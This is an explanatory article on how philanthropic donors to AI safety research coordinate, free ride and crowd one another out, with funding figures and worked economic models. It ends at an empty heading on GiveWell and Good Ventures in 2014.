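# Donor coordination and free riding in philanthropic funding of AI safety research

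## Who pays for AI safety research and why donors watch one another

Donor coordination is the task of working out who will pay when several funders want the same work done and any one of them could fund it. Each would rather another paid, because it could then use its own money to do good elsewhere. This comes up constantly in AI safety research, a young field that covers work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and on detecting when they are dangerous. A few donors supply most of the field's private money, and they often support the same groups. By most counts, the largest donor gives more than the rest combined.

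The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose recent work includes studying the personas that AI models adopt, asked donors for $400,000 in *Center on Long Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025* (2025). The money would pay for an expansion in 2026 and maintain twelve months of reserves. The group wanted to hire a researcher and a community coordinator. Forty people giving $10,000 each could supply the full amount. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), could also supply it easily. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and $400,000 is less than 0.04% of that.

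Suppose one of those forty donors thinks the expansion is worthwhile and gives $10,000. The counterfactual effect of her gift, meaning the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, depends on what other donors would have done. If no other donor would have stepped in, the group has $10,000 more to hire with. If Coefficient Giving would have topped the group up to $400,000 anyway, the group's budget is the same with or without her gift, and she has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $10,000 it kept. Her gift can still have a large effect in that case, provided Coefficient Giving has a good use for the money.

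Donors in this field care a great deal about counterfactual effects. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace this habit partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. They describe a dispute over the counterfactual effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little about the pace of AI and may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. An audit can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant.

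The Center's $400,000 is a funding gap, also called room for more funding, which is the additional money a project could use before its returns fall below some stated bar. A bar is necessary because gifts to a project usually have diminishing returns, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two possible 2026 budgets for the organization, which researches large strategic questions about advanced AI. The baseline is $4.1 million for about 12.9 full-time staff, and the expansion is $5.1 million for about 16.0. Both come to roughly $320,000 a post, so the additional staff would cost about as much per person as the baseline staff. If the extra million achieves less, the most likely reason is that the later hires are less good or have less urgent questions to work on. One donor may think the expansion clears her bar and another may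 not, and their estimates of the gap will then differ by $1 million even though they are using the same figures. Forethought's calculation of its gap to June 2027 is also uncertain because it assumes that spending stays flat from the end of 2026.

Publishing such a figure is a form of disclosure, which means telling donors, before they give, about the size of the gap, the quality of the project, or what others have given. Disclosure in AI safety is patchy. The blog post *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who started that platform for donors to coordinate their grants, on how hard it often is to tell how much room for funding an organisation has. Another attempt to fix this is grantmaking.ai, a public list of AI safety funding opportunities where donors can share evaluations. It had just launched a $1 million grant round when *Open Thread 441*, a July 2026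 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced it. It is not obvious that disclosure helps. On hearing that a group needs $400,000, one donor might give because there is room, while another might keep her money because she expects the big funder to close such a small gap.

### Safety research as a public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate as an example and contrast it with goods that lack one or both properties. An oil reserve is a private good because the owner can exclude others and a barrel burned is gone. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can exclude people, but one more user leaves no less for the others. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone can catch them and each catch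 leaves fewer.

Most published safety research, like a stable climate, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If a university lab finds a way to detect models that behave well only during testing, any developer can use the method, and people who never funded the lab are safer. This also weakens the incentive to fund such research. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company bears the cost of its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others, and that companies and countries may underinvest because they can count on what others spend. This is free riding, or giving less than one otherwise would because others' gifts provide the benefit anyway. Blomquist and colleagues base their argument on analogies with climate change and vaccines, and do not try to measure the underinvestment.

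Donors also differ from governments and firms in what they do with the money they save by free riding. A firm keeps it for its shareholders, whereas a donor who has already set money aside for good causes will probably give it to a different lab or to malaria nets if someone else funds the alignment lab. The world loses much less than when a firm free rides, and may even gain.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member has enough money and motive to provide a good whatever the others do. Somebody in such a group usually provides the good, so the smaller members have little reason to contribute. Blomquist and colleagues, who draw on Olson's book, apply the idea to great powers. It also fits AI safety donors fairly well, since Coefficient Giving could fund almost any single safety organization by itself and everyone knows it.

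Some safety work is not a public good, or is one only in part, because a company can keep the results as a trade secret. Other work pays for itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Firms have refined it at length because it makes the product better. But Trout expects firms to underfund exploratory research into systems that are safe by design or that come with formal guarantees. Such research costs a lot up front, and rivals can use the results for free.

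Trout infers the shortfall in AI safety research from the general economics of research, without measuring it. The nearest thing to data is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, and people can want that for many reasons. Trout also works at an AI insurance company and is arguing for compulsory insurance. Still, the distinction between research that companies would do anyway and research they would not matters to donors. A gift towards research that a company would have done anyway adds little to safety, and it frees the company's money for other plans, which may be of no use to the donor.

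Some cases are mixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each for safety work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The findings may be free to all, but the grants come as credits for Tinker, one of the company's products, so they also bring researchers onto its platform. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, which gives even public-spirited researchers a reason not to share everything.

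### The funders and their yearly sums

AI safety research had little funding until recently. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for all the years up to 2023. Coefficient Giving committed more than that, $352 million, in August 2026 alone. Its yearly total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and is expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

Those totals cover technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which roughly means training and recruiting people for the field. They count commitments, and one commitment can fund several years of work. Recent commitments include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab. So the billion probably overstates what researchers will spend in 2026.

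*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-2026 digest for grant seekers and grantmakers, is the fullest source on the other funders. Its compiler says the numbers are often best guesses from public information. In the table, Coefficient Giving's figures come from the organisation itself, and the rest come from the digest.

| Funder | Yearly sum | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M (2025); over $1B expected (2026) | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
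| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M (2025); about $350M expected (2026) | Money it directed, mostly on behalf of other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 (2025); about $250M expected (2026) | An estimate from grants announced by mid-2026 and a plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30M (2025); $100M planned (2026) | The 2026 plan comes from a job advertisement and may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (2025); $20–40M planned (2026) | Mostly grants to reduce extreme risks from AI; 89 grants in 2025 |
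| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (2025); $20M expected (2026) | A programme of AI safety science; 27 grants in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3M (mid-2026 estimate) | Small grants; the fund has posted no payout report in a long time |

Longview advises wealthy donors and also runs funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several evaluators to help give away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund takes donations from the public and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in cooperation between AI systems, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

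The least certain figure is the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By mid-2026 the foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and it planned to give away $1 billion during the year across all its causes. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, and it is unclear how much of the $250 million other funders would count as AI safety research. The compiler extrapolated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026.

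The digest leaves out government funding, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The shares below are therefore shares of philanthropic funding only.

### How concentrated the money is

The digest's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million, a little under three quarters. (The digest counts public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the organisation's own figure of $351 million covers a different set of grants.) For 2026, the expected sums total about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 56%, or about 65% without the guess for the OpenAI Foundation. These totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving gives to an organisation that makes grants itself.

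Another estimate suggests that funding is much less concentrated. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be between a fifth and two fifths. Yet the same article, which argues for bringing in more funders, describes giving by Coefficient Giving and its main backer as a concentrated share of the field. The most likely explanation is that the two figures differ in scope, since the $168 million appears to leave out AI policy grants and the larger total probably includes them. One large funder dominates on the digest's count, but its share is too uncertain to quote to the nearest percent.

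Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and the digest puts the total for all causes at around $1 billion. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the foundation's assets in late 2025 at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. AI safety is only one of the causes the couple funds. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced in November that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had now promised $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 through 2028. If a small donor's gift to AI safety saves Coefficient Giving $10,000, that money may well go to another cause, such as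 malaria nets.

The next big source of funding may be the staff of AI companies. In *The Flood*, Leicht wrote in July 2026 that many of them care deeply about AI safety and were about to become very rich as their employers went public, though he was writing more about political spending than research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety funding to the same stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic had gone public by late November. None of these writers gives a total for what staff already donate each year, and Coefficient Giving is planning for this money but says its size and timing are unclear.

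New donors of this kind would make the field more dependent on the AI industry, even as they reduced its reliance on one couple. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to AI valuations. If so, a crash would shrink several funders' budgets at once. There is little direct evidence of this exposure for Moskovitz. In mid-November 2025, Forbes India valued the couple's stake in Anthropic at $500 million, about a fortieth of the $21 billion in their fortune and foundation combined. However, that estimate predates Anthropic's listing and excludes any other assets they own whose value depends on AI.

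Because AI safety research has so few large funders, each has reason to ask what the others plan to do, especially when they support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters in 2025. Any of the three could have wondered how much of its share the other two would have covered if it had not given.

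Smaller donors mostly watch Coefficient Giving, but they can learn less from its bank balance than they might think. The organisation says staff time is the main limit on its work and expects to keep turning down good proposals. According to the digest, it has 70 people working on AI safety, while Longview, the next largest funder, has 13. A gap that would take little money to fill can stay open because nobody at Coefficient Giving has time to look into it, and a refusal is only weak evidence that the work is bad.

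People who advise small donors describe the funding situation differently. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, told readers that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered, and suggested that small donors give to partisan organisations and candidates that cannot take some kinds of institutional money. A year earlier, thezvi (2025), who evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had found in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many strong applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments roughly tripled between the two posts, so both assessments may have been right at the time.

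## Free riding and crowding out when returns diminish

A research lab can be underfunded because each donor counts only what the lab's work is worth to her and so stops giving too early. It can also lose gifts because its returns diminish, so donors give less once others have given. People often call both free riding, but they have different causes, and either can occur without the other.

Suppose two donors have 30 each and can give to a lab with constant returns, where every unit the lab receives is worth 1/25 to each donor. A donor's spending on herself has diminishing returns, and when she keeps x, her last unit is worth 1/x to her. She therefore gives until she has 25 left, which means giving 5. The other donor does the same, and the lab gets 10. But each unit given benefits both donors, so it is worth 2/25 to the pair. Both would be better off if each gave 17.5, which would bring the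 lab's total to 35, the best amount for the pair.

Yet neither donor reacts to the other. If a stranger gives the lab 6, the next unit is still worth 1/25 to each donor, so both still give 5, the lab has 16, and the stranger's gift crowds out nothing. Donors react to one another, as they do in AI safety, only when returns diminish.

### The standard model of private giving

Economists usually start from a model developed by Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person divides her income between her own consumption and gifts to a public good. She cares about the total given, not who gave it, and chooses the gift that suits her best, taking the other gifts as fixed. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts in which no donor would want to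 change her own gift given the others. Bergstrom and colleagues show that exactly one such equilibrium exists under very weak assumptions.

A simple case has n donors with wealth of 30 each. A donor who gives g when the total given is G has the utility

ln(30 − g) + ln(G),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because one more unit is worth 1/G when the total is G. Her last unit of private spending is worth 1 divided by the amount she keeps. She therefore gives until the amount she keeps equals the total given. If all n donors do this, they keep nG between them and give G, which has to add up to 30n. So the total is 30n/(n+1), and each donor gives 30/(n+1).

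The donors as a group do best when they give 15n in total. Each additional unit given is worth 1/G to every donor, or n/G in all, which equals the value of spending that unit privately when each donor gives half her wealth.

| Donors | Each gives | Total given | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 135 |
| 99 | 0.3 | 29.7 | 1,485 |

A donor would give 15 on her own, 10 if there were a second donor, and 3 if there were eight others. As more donors join, the total given approaches 30, while the best total grows without limit. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), writing about cooperation between countries, also note that the shortfall is particularly serious in large economies.

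Two donors who understand this problem still can't solve it just by talking. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so one can compare a donor's outcomes by multiplying what she keeps by the total given. In equilibrium, each donor scores 20 × 20 = 400. If both give 15, each scores 15 × 30 = 450, so both would prefer to agree on 15. But if one gives 15, the other does best by giving 7.5, which leaves her with 22.5 and the total at 22.5, for a score of about 506. Her partner scores about 338. Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement, so they need some way to enforce it.

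If an outside funder adds 6 in the two-donor case, both donors give less. Each donor cuts her gift by half a unit for every unit that others add, so each would at first drop from 10 to 7. But each then finds the other giving less and raises her own gift somewhat, until they settle at 8 each. The total rises from 20 to 22 (8 + 8 + 6). The funder's 6 adds only 2 to the project's funding because the donors together give 4 less, so crowding out is 67%. With nine donors, the same grant raises the total from 27 to 27.6, and crowding out is 90%.

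Crowding out is limited in this model because donors can't give less than zero. If the outside funder gives 30 or more, both donors stop giving, and each unit beyond 30 raises the total by a full unit. A very large grant therefore loses a smaller share to crowding out than a modest one. With two donors, a grant of 60 raises the total from 20 to 60, so 33% of the grant is crowded out.

### Why it doesn't matter which donor has the money

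The model's best-known result is that moving wealth from one donor to another need not change the total they give or what each keeps. If 5 moves from the second donor to the first, they have 35 and 25. The first donor now gives 15 and the second gives 5, but the total is still 20 and each still keeps 20.

This is the neutrality result, and it doesn't depend on logarithms. Warr observes that the amount each donor spends on herself depends only on prices and the total given. Adding up everyone's budgets gives an equation containing the group's total income but no individual incomes, so the total given can depend only on the group's total income and prices. In the example, each of the two donors keeps an amount equal to the total given, G, so 3G = 60 however the 60 is divided between them. Warr does not assume that donors have the same tastes or would give the same share of an extra dollar.

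The total also stays the same if the outside grant of 6 is funded by a tax of 3 on each donor. Each donor has 27 left and gives 7, the government adds 6, and the total is still 20. Crowding out is complete, compared with 67% above, because the tax makes the donors together poorer by the amount of the grant. An AI safety donor who learns of another foundation's grant has lost no money, so her case resembles the one without the tax.

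*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews the proofs of neutrality and stresses that the transfer must take place among people who already give and must not turn any of them into a non-giver. Transferring 15 instead of 5 leaves the donors with 45 and 15. The poorer donor now gives nothing and the richer one gives 22.5, so the total rises. If one donor has all the money, the total reaches 30, the amount that would have been best for two equal donors.

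Concentrating wealth can benefit even the people who give it up. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which people who give nothing transfer money to someone who does give, and everyone gains. Suppose one person has 60, four others have 20 each, and each person's welfare is the money they keep multiplied by the total given. Only the rich person gives, and she gives 30. If each of the others transfers 1 to her, she has 64 and gives 32, so the welfare of each of the four rises from 20 × 30 = 600 to 19 × 32 = 608. None of them would do this alone, because a transfer of 1 raises her gift by only 0.5. When all four do it, each gives up 1 and her gift rises by 2.

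In the laboratory, neutrality predicts groups' total giving fairly well and individuals' gifts less well. The experiment in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* changed group members' incomes without warning, sometimes making them more equal and sometimes less. The total given to the public good did not change, but individual members adjusted their gifts by less than the model predicts.

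The standard model also assumes that donors know one another's incomes, which AI safety donors often don't. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) instead assumes that each person knows only her own income and the probability distribution of everyone else's. In this model, when the government funds the public good with a proportional income tax, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. It can be more than one for one because the tax also makes incomes less variable, and in some versions of the model people give more on average when incomes are more variable.

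### The trouble with large groups, and warm glow

If the model described ordinary charity, hardly anyone would give. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the share of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. This happens in the logarithmic example when donors differ in wealth, because a person gives only if her wealth exceeds the total already given. If a hundred people have wealth of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the thirteen richest give about 87 between them and the rest give nothing. With a thousand people spread evenly over the same range, only the richest 44 give, or 4.4%.

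Real giving looks very different from the model. Andreoni and Payne (2013) report in *Charitable Giving* that most households give something each year and that average giving in the United States is nearly 2% of income. AI safety philanthropy, with its one dominant donor, looks more like the model than American charity does. That is only weak evidence for the model, because very unequal wealth could also explain the dominant donor, and small donors may not know or care about the field.

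Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, answered his own objection by adding warm glow, the satisfaction a person gets from her own act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. A donor who cares about both the total and her own gift is an "impure altruist". Another person's gift is no longer a perfect substitute for hers, because it gives her no warm glow. The model therefore no longer makes extreme predictions such as neutrality and complete crowding out by government.

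Adding a warm-glow term of ½ ln(g) to each donor's utility in the two-donor example raises each gift from 10 to 15, for a total of 30. An outside grant of 6 then raises the total to about 34.6, so crowding out falls from 67% to 23%. Each donor gives at least 10 however many donors there are, because she gets the warm glow even if her gift makes no visible difference to the total.

Warm glow protects a project from crowding out by making donors less sensitive to where money is useful. A donor who keeps giving to an AI safety lab after a large grant arrives may also keep giving when the lab has more than it can spend well, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Warm glow also leaves a lot unexplained. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking complain that the term has become a label for every motive that makes people unresponsive to other funding, such as habit,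 guilt, reputation and a sense of duty. Donors with these different motives would respond differently to news about a funding gap.

### How much crowding out researchers have found

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) reports the cleanest test of crowding out. The researchers paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had just had a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add any part of their own $40 or $46. Nobody else was buying books for that child. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one at random.

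The main comparison imitated a tax by moving $6 from the student to the foundation's gift. In one decision the foundation gave $4 and the student had $46, and in the other the foundation gave $10 and the student had $40. A student who cared only about how many books the child received would give $6 less in the second decision. On average, students gave 94 cents less for each dollar moved, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the foundation giving $28 or $34, crowding out was 77%. Some students had given everything or nothing and so could not adjust in both directions. Correcting for this raised the two estimates to 97% and 82%.

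Warm glow, the wish to give for its own sake, can explain the drop in crowding out. When a child already has plenty of books, the next one matters less, so warm glow accounts for more of the student's giving. But the evidence that crowding out fell at all is somewhat weak, with a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Another comparison in the experiment better matches the position of a donor who hears about another funder's grant, because the student had $40 throughout and only the foundation's gift changed. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, students cut their own by 64 cents for each added dollar. The cut was 22 cents smaller when the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, and the evidence for a difference was stronger than in the earlier comparison (p = 0.013). The logarithmic model, in which a single donor cuts her gift by 50 cents for every dollar from others,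 predicts a cut between these two.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated each student's motives. They classed 37 of the 85 as caring only about the child's books, 33 as caring about both the books and the act of giving, and 8 as giving only for the warm glow. The method could not classify the other seven because they gave all or nothing too often. The students were undergraduates who, on average, gave away about half of the money they had just been handed. They may have been more willing to adjust their gifts than people spending their own savings.

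Earlier experiments found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe one by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which crowding out was either zero or complete, depending on how the experimenters described the tax. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled the literature on government funding. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private gifts (95% confidence interval 58 to 70 cents). In studies that used real-world data, it was associated with 6 cents more. About two thirds of all the estimates were negative and one third positive.

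Governments and private donors may both favour good charities, which would hide some crowding out in real-world data. But experiments have features that increase the effect. De Wit and colleagues point out that a laboratory group usually has few donors and that participants are told plainly about the tax. Outside the laboratory, donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives, and they can't respond to grants they haven't heard of.

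Large AI safety donors only partly resemble laboratory participants. They follow one another's grants, and several publish what they fund, so they have the information that laboratory participants have, but nobody taxes them to pay for one another's grants. De Wit and colleagues say research on how foundations, businesses and households respond to one another's funding is rare. The figure of 64 cents comes mostly from studies of students and is a poor guide to how the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds when Coefficient Giving makes a grant.

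### When the charity stops asking

Gifts can also fall after a grant because the charity cuts back its fundraising. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 charities and found crowding out of about 75%. They then separated the effect of reduced fundraising from donors' own response to learning of the grant. In the working-paper version, they attribute between 70% and slightly more than 100% of the fall in gifts to reduced fundraising, depending on which charities they include. Where the figure exceeds 100%, donors responded to the grant itself by giving slightly more.

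Each $1,000 in grants also cut a charity's fundraising spending by $141, according to the working paper. On these figures, a charity that receives $1,000 loses about $750 in gifts, saves $141 on fundraising, and has roughly $390 more to spend on its work. Managers have reason to cut back on fundraising, since it takes time from the work they want to do and a grant makes it less urgent.

Andreoni's overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports that in Canadian data, people who gave directly to charities gave more after a government grant, and the whole fall in individual giving came from fundraising events. The rise in direct gifts is consistent with people taking a grant as a sign that a charity is good.

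Many charities apply for grants from Britain's National Lottery, but only some succeed. Researchers compared the incomes of about 5,000 successful and unsuccessful applicants from 2002 to 2005, before and after the decision. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reports that the grants did not crowd out other income, and that medium-sized charities attracted slightly more of it. The lottery did not choose winners at random, but the researchers found that its choices were unrelated to earlier trends in the charities' incomes.

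These studies suggest that free riding by donors is a smaller part of crowding out than the totals imply. An AI safety group that wins a large grant might skip its year-end appeal, and its small donors would then give less even if none of them had thought about what Coefficient Giving would do. In that case, the group could address the problem by continuing to ask, without any change to donors' incentives. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private gifts, which would give managers a reason to keep raising money.

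### Donors who have already set the money aside

In the standard model, a donor who gives less spends the savings on herself, but many AI safety donors would give them to another cause. The opposite extreme from the standard model is an impartial donor, who counts benefits to everyone equally and has already set the money aside for good causes.

Underfunding disappears if donors count everyone's benefits equally. In the earlier example, two donors have 30 each and logarithmic utility. If each wants to maximize the sum of their utilities, she values a unit given at 2/G, the benefit to both, and gives 15. The total of 30 is optimal. The donors still give less when others give more. If an outsider adds 6, each cuts her gift to 13.5 and the total rises to 33, so crowding out is 50%. These cuts are desirable, and the donors would choose them jointly, because the outsider's gift makes further giving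 less valuable.

| Two donors with 30 each | Total given | Best total | Total after an outside grant of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, constant returns | 10 | 35 | 16 |
| Self-interested, diminishing returns | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Impartial, diminishing returns | 30 | 30 | 33 |

Crowding out is therefore a poor measure of harm. It is zero in the first row of the table, where the donors fall furthest short of the best total, and 50% in the last row, where they give exactly that total.

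When donors have committed a fixed sum to giving, any money they withhold from one cause goes to another. Suppose the two donors will give away 60 in total, split between an AI safety lab and malaria nets, and both measure the good done as ln(lab's total) + ln(nets' total). The best division is 30 for each cause. If an outsider gives the lab 6, the donors move 3 from the lab to the nets, and both causes end up with 33. Crowding out at the lab is 50%, but the 3 it lost bought nets, which were worth just as much on the donors' own estimates. Someone who studied only the lab's accounts would miss this and could conclude that half the grant had been wasted.

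In this situation neither donor can gain by free riding. Suppose the first donor withholds 10 from the lab, hoping the second will cover it, and spends it on nets instead. The second donor sees the change and moves 10 from nets to the lab. Both causes end up with the same funding as before, so the first donor gains nothing, because she doesn't care which donor funds which cause. Agreements are also easy to keep because neither donor would do better by breaking one, whereas the self-interested donors both wanted to promise 15 and give 7.5.

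Neutrality also holds here in a stronger form. Impartial donors who agree act as if they shared one budget, so moving wealth between them changes neither the total nor the best division for any number of causes, as long as they can shift their gifts freely. In the two-cause example, the total stays at 60 and the best division stays at 30 and 30. Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods, and *On the private provision of two or more public goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2010) shows that ordinary donors facing several public goods typically give too little in total and produce the wrong mix.

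They can still get the division wrong if neither knows what the other plans to give. Each donor may hear that the lab is short of money, assume that the other is looking after the nets, and give 20 to the lab and 10 to the nets. The lab then has 40 and the nets have 20. This is a coordination failure, because both donors regret the result when they find out and a phone call beforehand would have prevented it. If they give one after the other, the second can correct the first's mistake, provided she can see the first gift and has enough money left.

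How closely real AI safety donors fit this picture depends on what they do with the money they save. Good Ventures fits fairly well because its fortune is largely committed to giving. A software engineer who gives the lab $10,000 in a good year, but spends the money on a kitchen when she hears that the lab is fully funded, fits the standard model, even if she thinks of herself as impartial. Some donors in between have a fixed giving budget but also like getting credit or being the person who got a new group started. Warm glow may lead them to fund a lab that another donor was about to fund anyway.

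Agreement is also a demanding condition, because the two donors in the example had to agree about the lab, the nets and how quickly returns fall in each. If both rank the lab first but one would spend the savings on nets and the other on preventing pandemics, each has a reason to let the other fund the lab.

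## Donors who share a first choice but not a second

Two donors who both rank an alignment lab first, but would spend any savings on different causes, face the “giver’s dilemma”. The name comes from a 2014 blog post, *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, by GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, mostly in global health. In the post's example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either finds out that the other plans to fill it, they do best to give the charity nothing and support another one. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to act, and neither has a reason to be honest about their plans. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be open and pay half each.

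### The dilemma as a game of chicken

GiveWell put no values on the outcomes, so the ones here are invented. Alice and Bob each have one unit of money. The project they both favour needs exactly one unit and is worth 10 to each of them, and a second unit adds nothing. A unit spent on a donor's own second choice is worth 6 to that donor and 2 to the other.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets | Sum |
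|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund the project | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only Alice funds it | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Only Bob funds it | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Neither funds it | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Each pays half | 14 | 14 | 28 |

If only Alice funds the project, she gets 10 from it and 2 from Bob's gift to his second choice, for a total of 12. Bob gets 10 from the project and 6 from his own gift, for a total of 16. If they split the cost of the project equally, each has half a unit left to give to a second choice. Each then gets 10 from the project, 3 from their own second choice and 1 from the other's, for a total of 14.

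If Bob is going to fund the project, Alice prefers 16 to 10 and stays out. If he isn't, she prefers 12 to 8 and funds it. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The match is loose, because a driver in the textbook game would rather both swerved than swerve alone, whereas Alice would rather fund the project alone than have Bob fund it too.

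The game has one equilibrium in which Alice pays and another in which Bob pays, and each donor prefers the one where the other pays. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both decide at random, for the case where they can't settle on either. Alice will only leave her decision to chance if funding and staying out are worth the same to her. If Bob funds the project with probability p, funding it gives her 10p + 12(1 − p) on average, and staying out gives her 16p + 8(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4. The same goes for Bob, so both stay out with probability 0.6 × 0.6, and the project goes unfunded 36% of the time. Both fund it 16% of the time, which gives it twice what it needs. Each donor gets 11.2 on average, which is less than the 12 Alice would get by agreeing to pay.

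The 36% depends on made-up values, but the general formula shows how the risk varies with the value of the second choice. If the shared project is worth v to each donor and her own second choice is worth a, each stays out with probability a/v, and the project goes unfunded with probability (a/v)². If the second choice were worth 9 instead of 6, the project would go unfunded 81% of the time, and if it were worth 3, 9% of the time. Donors with good alternatives are therefore the most likely to leave a shared favourite unfunded, although they also lose less when it happens. Real donors don't toss weighted coins, but Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes how the favourite could still go unfunded if each donor gives to her second choice straight away, assuming the other will fund the favourite.

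Now suppose that each donor's second choice is worth 6 to both of them. Both then get 16 whichever of them funds the project. Neither has a reason to hide anything, so one message settles who pays. If they can't communicate, though, the project still goes unfunded 36% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, because a/v doesn't depend on what one donor thinks of the other's second choice. Donors who agree completely can therefore fail just as often as donors who don't, but they can fix the problem more easily, because when second choices differ, a donor who says she won't fund the project may be bluffing, and the other knows it.

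In a comment on GiveWell's post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Alice and Bob pool what they know to try to agree on a second choice. One would then fund the shared favourite and the other would fund the second choice. She acknowledged that this relies on the strong assumption that they have similar values.

Paying half each works even when the donors' values differ. It produces the same total benefit as one donor paying for everything, but divides it evenly, so neither donor has much to gain from concealment. It is also stable, as long as neither donor will top up the other's share. If Alice gives half a unit and no more, Bob gets 14 by completing the project. If he withholds his half, he gets 7 if a half-funded project achieves nothing, or 12 if it achieves half as much as a fully funded one. But if he expects Alice to cover the shortfall, he gives nothing and gets 16. The arrangement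 therefore depends on Alice being willing to leave the project half-funded, which is hard for a donor who has plenty of money and thinks the project is excellent.

### How GiveWell and Good Ventures handled it in 2014

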